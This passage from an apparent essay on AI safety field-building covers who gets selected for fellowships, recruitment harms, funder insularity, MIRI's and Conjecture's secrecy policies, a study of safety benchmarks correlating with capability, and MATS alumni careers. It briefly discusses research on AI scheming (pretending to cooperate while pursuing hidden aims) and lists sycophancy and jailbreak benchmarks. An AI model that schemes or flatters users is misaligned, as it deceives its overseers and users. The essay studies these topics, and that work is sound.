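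Hurried selectors would probably overlook more good candidates, as the commenter feared, but they could still find more good candidates in total if more people applied. Suppose 200 people apply, 50 of them excellent, and selectors who spend an hour on each application recognise 90% of the excellent applicants, or 45. Wider outreach brings 1,000 applicants, 100 of them excellent. With the same total time, selectors have 12 minutes for each application and recognise only 60% of the excellent ones. They miss 40 instead of 5, but find 60 instead of 45. In this example, outreach reduces the number found only if selectors recognise fewer than 45% of the excellent applicants. Nobody has published this recognition rate for any programme in the field, but a programme could estimate its own by giving some applications a second, slower reading.

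Applying also takes time from people who are rejected. In the summer 2026 round, 678 people reached MATS's mentor groups without getting an offer. If each spent 20 hours on the application, close to the 22 hours one applicant recorded for an earlier round, together they spent nearly seven years of full-time work. Outreach without more places adds to this total, so anyone who wants more applicants should also want more places or a shorter form.

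The commenter worried about weak peers, and also suspected that a high density of talent attracts the best people more than a large field does. This fits the experience of Kaufman, who joined Harvard's reading group, thought the people were extremely cool and made most of his close friends there. But Kidd is mostly asking for more organisations and programmes, and a field of many small groups can grow without lowering the density of talent in any of them. The risk is greatest for beginners' groups in places with few strong members.

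### Harm done by recruiting

In an appendix to her post, Bergal describes how capacity-building can do harm. Recruiters may misrepresent important ideas to the public, alienate people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, or empower people who make the field worse. Her example of a substantial harm is Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whose foundation funded many people and projects in the field before his exchange went bankrupt. She thinks the good has far outweighed the harm, but calls this a "personal best guess" and does not address most of the opposing arguments.

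A commenter went further and argued that if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as a result of recruiting people to worry about AI, recruitment has probably done much more harm than good so far. Bergal replied that anyone who blames the movement for these companies should also credit it with the wider effort to prevent a catastrophe. She thinks that without the movement, the world would have gained little time and would be facing the same risks with less understanding of them. Habryka also argued for counting the benefits as broadly as the costs, though he found it quite plausible that the net effect is negative.

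The commenter's argument is about past recruits, but a funder has to decide about the next one. Bergal expects future recruits to speed up AI much less than earlier ones did, because so much money now goes into AI for other reasons. That seems right for an ordinary engineer who joins a company with thousands of staff, but it is less reassuring about someone who might start the next such company.

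Bergal's confidence also depends on who runs the capacity-building. She expects most of it to go very well when it is run by "thoughtful, high-context individuals", meaning people who know the field well. So she wants the field to be open to many newcomers, but with some judgement about who recruits them. Habryka also thinks some capacity-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. He would look at whether it mostly sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI, or to places where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening.

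### People who think alike

Bergal's team also illustrates the other complaint about gatekeeping, that the money for training, research and recruitment comes from a few sources, so a few people's opinions can affect who is admitted at every stage. Transformer's December 2025 article on the field's insularity reported that Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to powerful AI, and that a "tight circle" of donors connected to effective altruism pays for many of the field's training programmes. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

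Friendship also affects who gets in. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take someone he already knows, because he has to vet a stranger. This is sensible for one busy person, but if everybody does it, an outsider needs friends in Berkeley or London before anyone will look at their work. The researcher David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary machine learning venues. One reason they gave was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

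Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that several overlapping groups have merged into a single "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. They studied how this community recruits people and produces knowledge in web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They begin with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the forums and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and then realises how much influence the same community has over companies, the media and governments.

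Bergal's survey respondents described much the same route, and her team counts it as a success. Ahmed and colleagues see it as a way for a community to pass on its assumptions along with its skills. Both descriptions can be true. But their study analyzes how the community works and doesn't test whether its beliefs are mistaken. A field can train newcomers in shared methods and values and still often be right, as physics is.

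Other critics think the field defines its subject too narrowly. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate in *AI safety on whose terms?* (Science, 2023). In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh tried to measure what safety research covers. On 1 November 2023, they searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers that combined terms for AI with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential papers. This gave them 2,783 papers, of which they kept 383 after checking each for relevance.

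They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as models that fail when their input is slightly corrupted. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, such as an AI tampering with its own rewards, and included the few papers that directly discuss existential risk. They argue from this that AI safety continues ordinary safety engineering, as in aviation or medicine, and that equating it with existential risk may shut out people who care about safety for other reasons.

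The breadth they found comes partly from their method. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, so the search was likely to return a lot of work on noisy data. As they point out, they also left out forums such as LessWrong and most preprints, where much of the research by the people under criticism appears. The review shows that many researchers outside the circle have relevant skills, but not that fellowships turned them away or that talk of extinction put them off.

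Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that some technical problems are the same in today's AI systems and in those that might cause a catastrophe. For example, a method that stops attackers from fooling an image classifier might help to protect a far more powerful system. This partly answers selectors who doubt that a better way to handle mislabelled photographs will help to prevent a catastrophe. Where the skills carry over, a programme loses little by admitting someone who has never thought about extinction, provided it can teach them about that risk.

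People inside the field share some of these complaints. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (April 2026) notes that when 17 prominent safety experts were asked two years earlier about the community's biggest mistakes, they complained most about "overly theoretical argumentation" and "being too insular". The article adds that women are rare in technical roles and that people whom AI already affects, such as content moderators in Nairobi, have little say.

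The argument is mostly about political campaigning, however, where numbers matter in a way that they don't in a laboratory. The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a popular movement might drop extinction risk in favour of causes with wider appeal. This is a serious objection to a broad campaign, but a weaker one to hiring a wider range of researchers, who can each work on a different problem without agreeing on a common message.

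### When every selector makes the same mistake

Selectors who think alike can all reject the same good idea and leave its author with nowhere else to go, which no single bad selector could do. Suppose five selectors each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good but unfamiliar idea. If they judge independently, all five will reject it about once in 3,000 cases. If they all rely on the same few people's opinions, all five will reject it one time in five, even though each selector is no more likely to be wrong than before.

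Kidd's own career shows why it matters that rejected applicants have other places to go. According to the career summary in Bergal's post, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Center on Long-Term Risk both turned him down. He then got into the MATS pilot and later sent one of its organisers a document on how to improve the programme, which led to a job helping to run it.

The same effect can lead a whole field to pursue a bad idea. When a big funder likes a topic, fellowships take on mentors who work on it. Fellows then choose it because it leads to jobs, and the many papers that result make it look important to the next funder. The critics' favourite example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the step-by-step computations inside a model. Transformer reported that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided"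 and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. Academics who study language models complained that the newcomers kept reinventing existing methods. Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its work on the subject the same week the article appeared.

Under the article, an AI Safety Camp organiser told Transformer that the camp had a surge of interpretability teams in 2021. The organiser supported them then because the research looked cool, but now thinks the field rushed into it and hasn't made much progress on what matters. Kidd still thinks interpretability could use more people. Researchers may also crowd into a topic because it is promising, so crowding alone doesn't prove a mistake. It would be worrying if the funders, mentors and fellows had each taken the others' enthusiasm as evidence that the topic was promising.

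Transformer's other example is research on scheming, in which an AI pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own aims. A team of researchers compared this work to attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language, when scientists hoping for a result read too much into the animals' behaviour. The team noted that most papers claiming to find scheming came from a small, overlapping group of authors who all expect very powerful AI soon. The team didn't dismiss the danger but wanted more rigorous evidence. A reviewer who doubts that such AI is near would be more likely to ask whether a model was scheming or just confused, and a field that selects for shared beliefs has fewer of those reviewers.

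Independent selectors are also more likely to let a harmful project through. Suppose each of the five has a 20% chance of approving such a project by mistake. The chance that at least one approves it is 67% if they judge independently, but only 20% if they share one opinion. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with funders in place of researchers. So independence helps most with ordinary research, where a bad project mainly wastes its own budget and a missed idea may be a serious loss. For a project that could release a dangerous technique or start another frontier AI company, the field is safer if the selectors talk to one another first.

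### Attempts to widen the circle

Kidd agrees that the field can easily concentrate too heavily on the most prominent agendas. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, he said that MATS tries to counter this by deliberately making some "diversity picks" when it chooses mentors and by putting people who disagree with one another on the selection committee. MATS also requires people involved to declare conflicts of interest, including those with partners, colleagues and frequent collaborators.

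Choosing varied mentors is probably the most useful of these, because mentors go on to choose fellows and topics. But one committee still decides which kinds of disagreement are worth having. The critic who accused MATS of drifting towards easy, useless problems was thinking of two mentors the programme had stopped supporting. Kidd said that both do important research, and that the decision was tough and drew on the committee's advice and feedback from past fellows. The critic praised MATS as the best-run organisation he had encountered, but said that deferring to a committee was no excuse for getting priorities wrong. A MATS applicant with no doctorate or coding skills reported a related problem. They wanted time to think about the nature of intelligence, but most mentors seemed to want help testing a specific hypothesis.

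Several readers of Transformer thought its criticism was out of date. One pointed out that BlueDot Impact now advertises on LinkedIn to reach people outside the field's usual networks, and that companies, governments, universities and nonprofits take very different approaches to safety research. Another said that most MATS fellows publish at a mainstream conference, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had offered £15 million in grants as part of a push to involve academics but could fund only half of the projects it wanted to. If that is right, there are more good proposals from outside those networks than money to fund them. The institute's grants do more for independence than the advertisements, because a government funder can back someone whom Coefficient Giving would reject, while applicants who come through LinkedIn may still be selected by the same people.

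There is also evidence that insiders disagree more than they seem to. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) describes interviews with 17 safety experts, apparently the same 17 who complained about insularity. Many held the traditional view that the main danger is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to this view than expected and found the field split on many important questions. Seventeen people can't represent a field of more than a thousand, and prominent experts may feel freer to disagree than applicants who need grants.

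Kidd expects the field to depend less on a few fashionable agendas as it grows. A commenter on his post expected the reverse, arguing that anyone who wants to scale up a lot needs Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose outlook is close to Anthropic's. On that view, growth would bring in more people without adding anyone new to select them. New donors may soon change this. A commenter on Bergal's post expects people connected with Anthropic to give a lot more money to AI safety, and thinks the field will then be short of good people and projects to fund. Coefficient Giving would matter less, but many of the new donors would have made their fortunes from the same AI company.

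## The case for vetting projects rather than people

New donors will have to judge projects as well as people, because the same researcher can do both useful and harmful work. Suppose a physics graduate wins a fellowship, builds a tool that catches deceptive models, and then accidentally discovers a way to train models faster. Her application could not have revealed that discovery, but someone who reads her draft before she publishes it can advise her not to release it.

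Trust in a researcher can also make people overrate their research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) complains that papers by safety teams or famous safety researchers often count as safety work by default, even when different authors and some reframing would make them ordinary capabilities papers. This is a reason to judge the work separately from its author.

### Funders who look for harm

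A funder can stop a harmful project before it starts. The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for Hobbhahn's first safety research, shared managers with a newer funder, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. According to its page *Our grantmaking process*, the newer fund tries to reject projects with a "sufficiently high probability of large downside risks". It worries most about work that could make AI progress much faster and work that companies could easily use for safety-washing. The page gives no threshold for that probability.

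One manager investigates each application, writes an assessment and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers read the application and assessment, then add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average exceeds a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. If four managers give +5 and a fifth gives −4, the average is 3.2 and the project is funded. That is a bad result if the fifth manager was the only one to notice the danger. But averaging also prevents a single enthusiast from funding something the others think harmful, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. The managers' errors probably aren't independent, since the others read the first manager's assessment before scoring.

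The fund also looks at applicants' track records, and it avoids people who might commit academic fraud or create a hostile environment for inquiry. This makes sense because the danger in a project depends partly on who will handle the results.

Reviewing projects lets a funder start small and reassess later. The Long-Term Future Fund was the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders doubted the value of public technical communication outside papers and dense blog posts. It made the grant partly to find out whether such videos could work. The videos have reached hundreds of thousands of new people, and the fund's managers consider the grant one of their better ones. The managers chose this example knowing how it turned out, but a funder that reviews each project separately can stop paying when an experiment goes badly.

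Most rejected projects were probably not dangerous. In *The Grant Decision Boundary*, the Long-Term Future Fund published fictionalised versions of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, including a six-month stipend for independent safety research, to show donors what more money would buy. Bergal (2023), writing for the fund, reported that it raised its bar at the end of 2022 because less money was available, and that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Those projects would have been rejected for lack of money, not because they had become more harmful.

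Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in 2023. The review was fairly quick. The median response took 29 days over the period Bergal covered, which is a tolerable wait for someone planning six months of research.

The fund's managers have since decided to close it. One of them explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that many of the most exciting grants were legally complicated or risked the reputation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. The manager had started considering a narrower range of grants to suit the charity. A grantmaker in that position may reject a project because it endangers the funder, even if it is harmless to everyone else. The manager also thinks the fund's record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people, and didn't want a new team to inherit its name.

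About a quarter of the remaining money, $0.9 million, will go to a new Transformative AI Fund, which accepts applications at any time and requires no introduction. The managers will distribute the other $2.8 million, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka recently started. Evaluators there rank the projects, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and how closely. Funders who want to fund the same project share the cost. The first round is expected to give away $15–25 million. Under this system, a single funder may be able to get a project started even if the evaluators everyone else follows think it is harmful. A reader of the announcement also worried that, in such a small field, much of the money will go to friends and former colleagues of the people allocating it.

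### MIRI stops publishing by default

Some research looks harmless until it is done, so reviewers can assess a project again before publication. In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, used two analogies in MIRI's *2018 Update* to explain the danger of publishing alignment ideas. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation, which makes the answer more trustworthy but doesn't make the computer any faster. Probability theory can't classify a photograph of a cat on its own, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares thought MIRI should spread its ideas as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, but that publishing them might speed up AI if they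 were like probability theory. He thought it could take years to find out which, so he wanted to err on the side of delaying publication.

Soares also thought that fear of causing harm was making MIRI's researchers less creative. Some of them, including him, shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. Under the new policy, researchers could share an idea with colleagues first and worry about its dangers only when someone wanted to publish it. The policy also had reasons that had little to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, writing for outsiders took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders would get much from its half-formed ideas.

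He admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with researchers elsewhere who cared about the same problems. A commenter on *On MIRI's new research directions* thought the decision made sense for an institute concerned only with its own research but was a very bad strategy for building a field. Newcomers can't learn from results they never see. Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the policy would at least produce evidence about what happens when an organisation adopts one like it.

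MIRI's policy of keeping research unpublished produced less evidence than Soares might have hoped. Two years later, he wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the unpublished research he was most excited about had "largely failed". He wasn't sure whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders could hardly help him work out which, since they hadn't seen the research. Open research fails too, so this doesn't show that secrecy was to blame. People outside MIRI also can't tell whether the policy kept a dangerous idea from spreading.

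MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020, and it warned readers that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. Because MIRI had a policy of reviewing each result before release, outsiders who wanted to know if the money was well spent had to rely mainly on their opinion of MIRI's staff.

In 2023 MIRI changed direction. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it now expected to prioritize policy and communications over research. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

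### Conjecture's rules for secrets

Conjecture, an AI safety company founded in March 2022, published a more detailed system in its *Internal Infohazard Policy (2022)*. The policy covers only information that could bring AGI closer, such as a technique for training networks faster. Even the fact that Conjecture was interested in using a known technique for that purpose could count, because it might draw attention to the technique.

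Conjecture classes every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, while a private one is open to a named group, such as everyone at Conjecture and another organisation. The company justified these lists with a calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all its secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.95 to the power 30, or 21%. Even at 99% each, it is 74%.

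Conjecture's policy made it easier to keep a project secret than to make it public. Anyone could ask to start a project in secret, and the company's head, Connor Leahy, had to justify a refusal. Making a private project public required the agreement of every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. The company was considering Yudkowsky and Christiano for that role. The unanimity rule creates the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because a single member can block a harmless publication. If a project has six members and each would independently approve a harmless publication 90% of the time, all six would approve it only 53% of the time, and the outsiders would still have to vote.

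Conjecture accepted that drawback because nobody can take back a leaked secret. But it also wrote that 99% of ideas are not solutions and are valuable only because people share them. An overly cautious reviewer would lose most of that value by keeping them secret. The policy gives five examples of dangerous leaks and otherwise leaves the decision to the project leader and Leahy. Leahy was also to decide whether a leak was intentional, which would be a reason for dismissal. The company planned to write better guidelines after some months of experience.

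*A retrospective after 8 months of work* (November 2022) reported that many organisations had praised the company's policy but none had publicly adopted a similar one. The company knew of only one that had done so privately. Meanwhile, AI companies kept releasing more capable systems. A small company can do little about that by keeping its work secret, unless it has an idea that the others lack.

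In the retrospective, Conjecture also promised to publish everything that wasn't dangerous more quickly. It had spent months polishing papers, partly to impress funders, and after talking with interpretability researchers it believed the field was losing a lot of knowledge because nobody wrote up short experiments.

In interpretability, safety research is hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. Conjecture published a paper suggesting that researchers study geometric regions called polytopes instead of individual neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. It later judged that the idea had negligible practical value, so publishing it was probably safe. A finding that told engineers how to change a network's behaviour would be much more useful for safety, but it might also help them build a stronger network. The best results are therefore the hardest for reviewers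 to decide on, and delaying them also does the most harm.

### Checking what a safety score measures

A researcher may believe that her work improves safety when it mostly makes models more capable. Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, proposed a way to check the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers use to support such claims.

They collected 26 chat models' scores on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled the scores on each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This single combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used each model's score on it as a measure of general capability.

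Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Identical rankings have a correlation of 100%, and opposite rankings have a correlation of −100%. With five models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking gives 90%. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability about as strongly may be another capability test. The researchers considered any correlation below 40% low.

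Some of their results for chat models appear below. They adjusted the scores so that higher always means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 78.7% |
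| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A company could improve its scores on these by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. More capable models did better on tests of ethics knowledge, but they also did better on tests of weapons knowledge and were more likely to flatter users.

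A benchmark can mix safety and capability even when it seems to measure something specific. The Brier score, for example, is a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and lower is better. Suppose one model gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right and always reports 90% confidence, while another gets 60% right and always reports 60%. Neither has any calibration error. But the Brier score also includes the term *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of correct answers. This is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated. Across the chat models tested, Brier score performance had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

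Ren and colleagues want anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability. A funder could also ask applicants for this figure, which is easy to calculate once the models' scores are available. It would help the funder avoid paying for work on problems that larger models will solve anyway.

But a high correlation doesn't show that a particular project will speed up AI. If a researcher's method reduces one model's false answers without changing its other abilities, it has made that model more truthful, even if benchmark scores track capability across different models. Ren and colleagues know this, but they doubt that researchers will stick to such comparisons. They cite a bias benchmark whose creators included some unambiguous questions only as a point of comparison. Google DeepMind still reported results on those questions as a measure of safety.

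Even a low correlation doesn't show that the benchmark measures anything worthwhile or that a project is harmless. A method that makes a model more polite may leave its test scores unchanged and still attract customers and investors, which is the main complaint about RLHF. The correlations also change over time. Ren and colleagues think some older tests of resistance to misleading inputs once measured something distinct from capability but now mostly track it. Their results cover models from 2024 or earlier, so anyone using the correlations to vet a project today should recalculate them with newer models.

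### Limiting access, or moderating later

Some research is worth doing but too dangerous to share with everyone. Conjecture's lists let a few people work on such a project without publishing it. MIRI wanted to be able to share particular findings only with other closed research groups or people who took security seriously.

A developer can control access to a model the same way. A researcher who studies how models help with biological weapons may need a version that doesn't refuse her questions. The developer can check who she is and what she plans to do, give her that version for that study alone, and monitor how she uses it. This suits dual-use research better than a permanent verdict on her character, because she may need the unrestricted model for one experiment and have no good reason to keep it afterwards. But the developer then decides who may look for faults in its own product, and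 it could turn away a critic on security grounds. It also has no such control over a model that anyone can download, and Esvelt needed nobody's permission to retrain one to help with pandemic agents.

Forum moderators judge finished work, so they don't have to predict how it will turn out. They can save readers' time by removing a weak post or no longer promoting it. They can do much less about a dangerous post once it is public. Conjecture's policy is to treat LessWrong and similar forums as public, and to have staff assume that anything they post there will stay public permanently.

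Readers' votes have the same weakness, and voters may be poor judges. One commenter on MIRI's 2024 update said that posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum take little effort to write but reach decision-makers surprisingly often. Another replied that this isn't necessarily good, because the people who judge blog posts often lack the expertise to tell truth from convincing nonsense. Peer review uses experts, but the first commenter estimated that it takes ten to a hundred times as long as getting an article into the media.

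### What a reviewer of projects can't see

Whether such delays are worthwhile depends partly on when dangerous AI will arrive. If it is close, a safety result that spends two years under review may come too late. Soares also thought that MIRI's theories would then have less time to influence capabilities research, so there would be less reason to hide them. But Conjecture pointed out that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. Short timelines therefore favour brief delays for results that engineers could use immediately, and weaken the case for keeping abstract theory secret indefinitely.

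Reviewing a project also reveals little about what its author will do next. The MIRI workshop participant who went on to do capabilities research at OpenAI might have passed any review of a first safety project. A funder can refuse someone's next grant, but people who take a job at an AI company don't need one. Someone who worries mainly about careers like this still has a reason to vet people, although anyone vetting that participant would also have found the move to OpenAI hard to predict.

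A project may become important in ways its reviewers don't expect. A cautious funder who saw Christiano's unpromising RLHF prototype in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, would probably have approved the work.

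## Where the people who enter end up

Checking where people work is easier than predicting what they will discover. A training programme could do harm even if every project in it were safe, because its graduates might go on to make AI more capable. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* called this their "big concern" about recruitment but didn't know how large the effect was. Most of the available evidence comes from MATS.

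### What MATS has reported

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working or interning on capabilities. Most of the remaining fifth were doing something else. One was a postdoctoral researcher on unrelated topics who still thought about alignment in their spare time.

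The 1.4% represents one person. MATS first published 7%, then corrected it because that figure included two people who finished the programme too late for the report and two who answered the survey too late. Including the two late respondents would make the share 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS thinks this would be misleading because it would still leave out other alumni who answered late.

MATS describes the three capabilities jobs in another copy of the analysis. Two were at Anthropic, one of them on the team for pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. The third was at an incubator, working on "AI safety-boosting startups", which doesn't sound much like capabilities research. Respondents chose their own labels, and a few people on safety teams at AI companies ticked both alignment and capabilities.

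With so few people, chance matters a lot. If 5% of alumni worked on capabilities, a random sample of 72 would include at most one of them about 12% of the time. The sample also wasn't random, and people who have left for capabilities research may be less willing to answer a safety programme's questions. About 85 alumni didn't reply. If 10% of them worked on capabilities, the share among all alumni would be about 6%, more than four times the published figure.

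Kidd gave newer estimates in November 2025, in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. He thought that 80% of alumni worked on AI safety and about 2% worked on capabilities at leading AI companies. He estimated that 27% of those in safety, or 22% of all alumni, worked at for-profit companies. He had first written that the 27% were at the leading developers, then corrected himself. For-profit companies also include safety start-ups such as Goodfire, which does interpretability research.

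Kidd didn't say how many people these percentages covered. In its advertisement for the summer 2026 programme, MATS counted 446 fellows over four years and also said that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security. If his estimates apply to all 446, about 357 work on safety, 96 of them at companies, and nine work on capabilities at leading developers. The remaining 80 or so, about 18%, are in neither group.

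A survey of MATS alumni from the third quarter of 2025 is limited evidence of where they end up. It had 123 respondents, and *Where do MATS alumni go?*, part of the unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data, warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. That piece also gives inconsistent figures. Its summary puts 50–80% or more of respondents at AI safety organisations, but its table puts the share between 83% and 100% for every cohort. The table's categories also overlap, so readers can't separate safety staff at AI companies from capabilities staff.

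The least favourable figure comes from a 2026 comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The commenter, apparently Kidd, since they refer to "our alumni", said MATS's career data showed eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job.

### From 40 to 1 to 8 to 1

Kidd's 2025 estimates imply that 40 alumni work on safety for every one who works on capabilities. If 80% of alumni still work on safety, a ratio of 8 to 1 means that 10% work on capabilities, compared with 2% in his earlier estimate. For 446 alumni, that would be about 45 people instead of nine. An extra 36 people are unlikely to have moved into capabilities research in less than a year, so the two ratios probably measure different things.

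The 2% covered only capabilities work at leading AI companies. The newer figure may also include people such as an engineer who improves models at a small start-up. Kidd's estimates left out 18% of alumni, and if people like this made up eight of those 18 percentage points, the total would rise from 2% to 10%.

The comment also describes the data as "longitudinal", meaning that they follow people over time, so they may include people who worked on capabilities for a year and then left. The data may also cover people who don't answer surveys. In 2024, MATS told a reader that it was looking up where each of its alumni worked, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. Any of these differences could raise the capabilities count even if no one had changed jobs.

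The comment gives no definitions or headcounts, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. MATS seems dissatisfied with its own records. In September 2026 it advertised for someone to collect and check data on fellows' careers, and *Impact Analyst* (MATS, 2026) calls the programme's understanding of its impact "more qualitative than it should be". Still, if the comment is Kidd's, he had reason to prefer the higher ratio, so 8 to 1 is the safer figure to use.

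### The break-even ratio

Whether a ratio of 8 safety researchers to 1 capabilities researcher is good depends on how much harm each capabilities researcher does. Suppose a safety researcher does 1 unit of good and a capabilities researcher does *h* units of harm. The break-even ratio, at which the good offsets the harm, is then *h* to 1. At 8 to 1, the net effect per capabilities researcher is 8 − *h*, which is negative only if a capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good.

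Kidd thinks the harm is far smaller than that. In a May 2023 post for MATS, he estimated that one additional median safety researcher offsets the harm from 5 to 10 median capabilities researchers, which makes the break-even ratio 0.1 to 0.2. He reasoned that most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety had more easy problems left to solve. He thought it very unlikely that MATS produced even one to five capabilities researchers per cohort. If it did, he thought the good done by the other fellows would far outweigh the harm.

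According to the 2026 comment, one safety researcher is worth closer to 100 capabilities researchers, though 10 "isn't crazy". At 100, the break-even ratio is 0.01, so eight safety researchers would offset 800 capabilities researchers.

Another commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* defended this way of thinking with invented numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group. The number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher falls from ten to seven. The commenter considered this a big improvement, even though half of the programme's graduates went into capabilities.

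A simple model shows why that ratio might matter. Suppose dangerous AI will arrive once capabilities researchers have done 100,000 person-years of work. The original 10,000 would take ten years, during which the 1,000 safety researchers would do 10,000 person-years of safety work. With the programme's graduates, dangerous AI would arrive about six months sooner, but 1,500 safety researchers would do nearly 14,300 person-years of work before then. In this model, one extra safety researcher makes up for ten extra capabilities researchers because the capabilities field is ten times as large. If it were 100 times as large, one would make up for 100. The 2026 comment doesn't explain why the estimate rose, but it would rise in this model if capabilities research grew faster than safety research.

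The model assumes that more people can make up for less time. Those who think the most important safety work has to happen in sequence would consider the lost six months a much greater loss. The model also treats everyone in a group as equally productive, and Kidd's values are for median researchers. Someone hired to pretrain a company's best models is probably more productive than the median. Even so, with a break-even ratio of 0.1, eight median safety researchers would offset 80 median capabilities researchers. MATS's typical capabilities researcher would have to do over 80 times as much harm as the median one to make the total negative. A few people could do that much harm, but it seems unlikely that the typical one does.

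### When company safety staff count as harmful

So far, every safety job has counted as good. Remmelt Ellen and others think that safety work inside leading AI companies does harm. If they are right, some of MATS's apparent successes are people doing harm. The table shows the results per 100 alumni, first with Kidd's 2025 estimates and then with the 8 to 1 figure. The total turns negative if the harm per harmful person, divided by the good per helpful person, exceeds the number in the last column.

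| Who does harm | Helpful | Harmful | Total turns negative above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities staff (2%) | 80 | 2 | 40 |
| Capabilities staff (8 to 1) | 80 | 10 | 8 |
| Capabilities staff (2%) and safety staff at companies | 58 | 24 | 2.4 |
| Capabilities staff (8 to 1) and safety staff at companies | 58 | 32 | 1.8 |

Counting company safety staff as harmful changes the result much more than the dispute over the number of capabilities researchers does. But the 24 includes all safety staff at for-profit companies, some of which don't build powerful models. If only half of the 24 do harm, the counts are 69 and 13, and the total turns negative above 5.3. The calculation also makes the strong assumption that a safety researcher at a company does as much harm as a capabilities researcher.

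All these thresholds are well above Kidd's break-even ratio of 0.1 to 0.2, so by his values MATS does good in every row. However, someone who thinks company safety work is harmful will probably reject his values too. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, the person who used to recruit for MIRI told Kidd that they would feel very alarmed by the 27% if they were in his position. Kidd thought the worry was valid but disagreed that these alumni did harm on balance.

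Another commenter there raised an objection that doesn't depend on harm. A sceptic could say that MATS mainly recruits and trains machine learning talent for AI companies, and question why scarce charitable money should make hiring easier for companies that are extremely rich. Kidd had a partial answer elsewhere in the discussion. He said that Anthropic struggles to find people who share its mission, and that it wants such people above all for its safety teams. If so, MATS may change who gets these jobs, but Anthropic also has a reason to pay for the training itself.

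MATS reviewed the spring 2024 extension of its programme, in which some fellows continued their research, and found that most were aiming to work at a leading AI developer. It found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and succeeded, but the review was early and some may have got in later.

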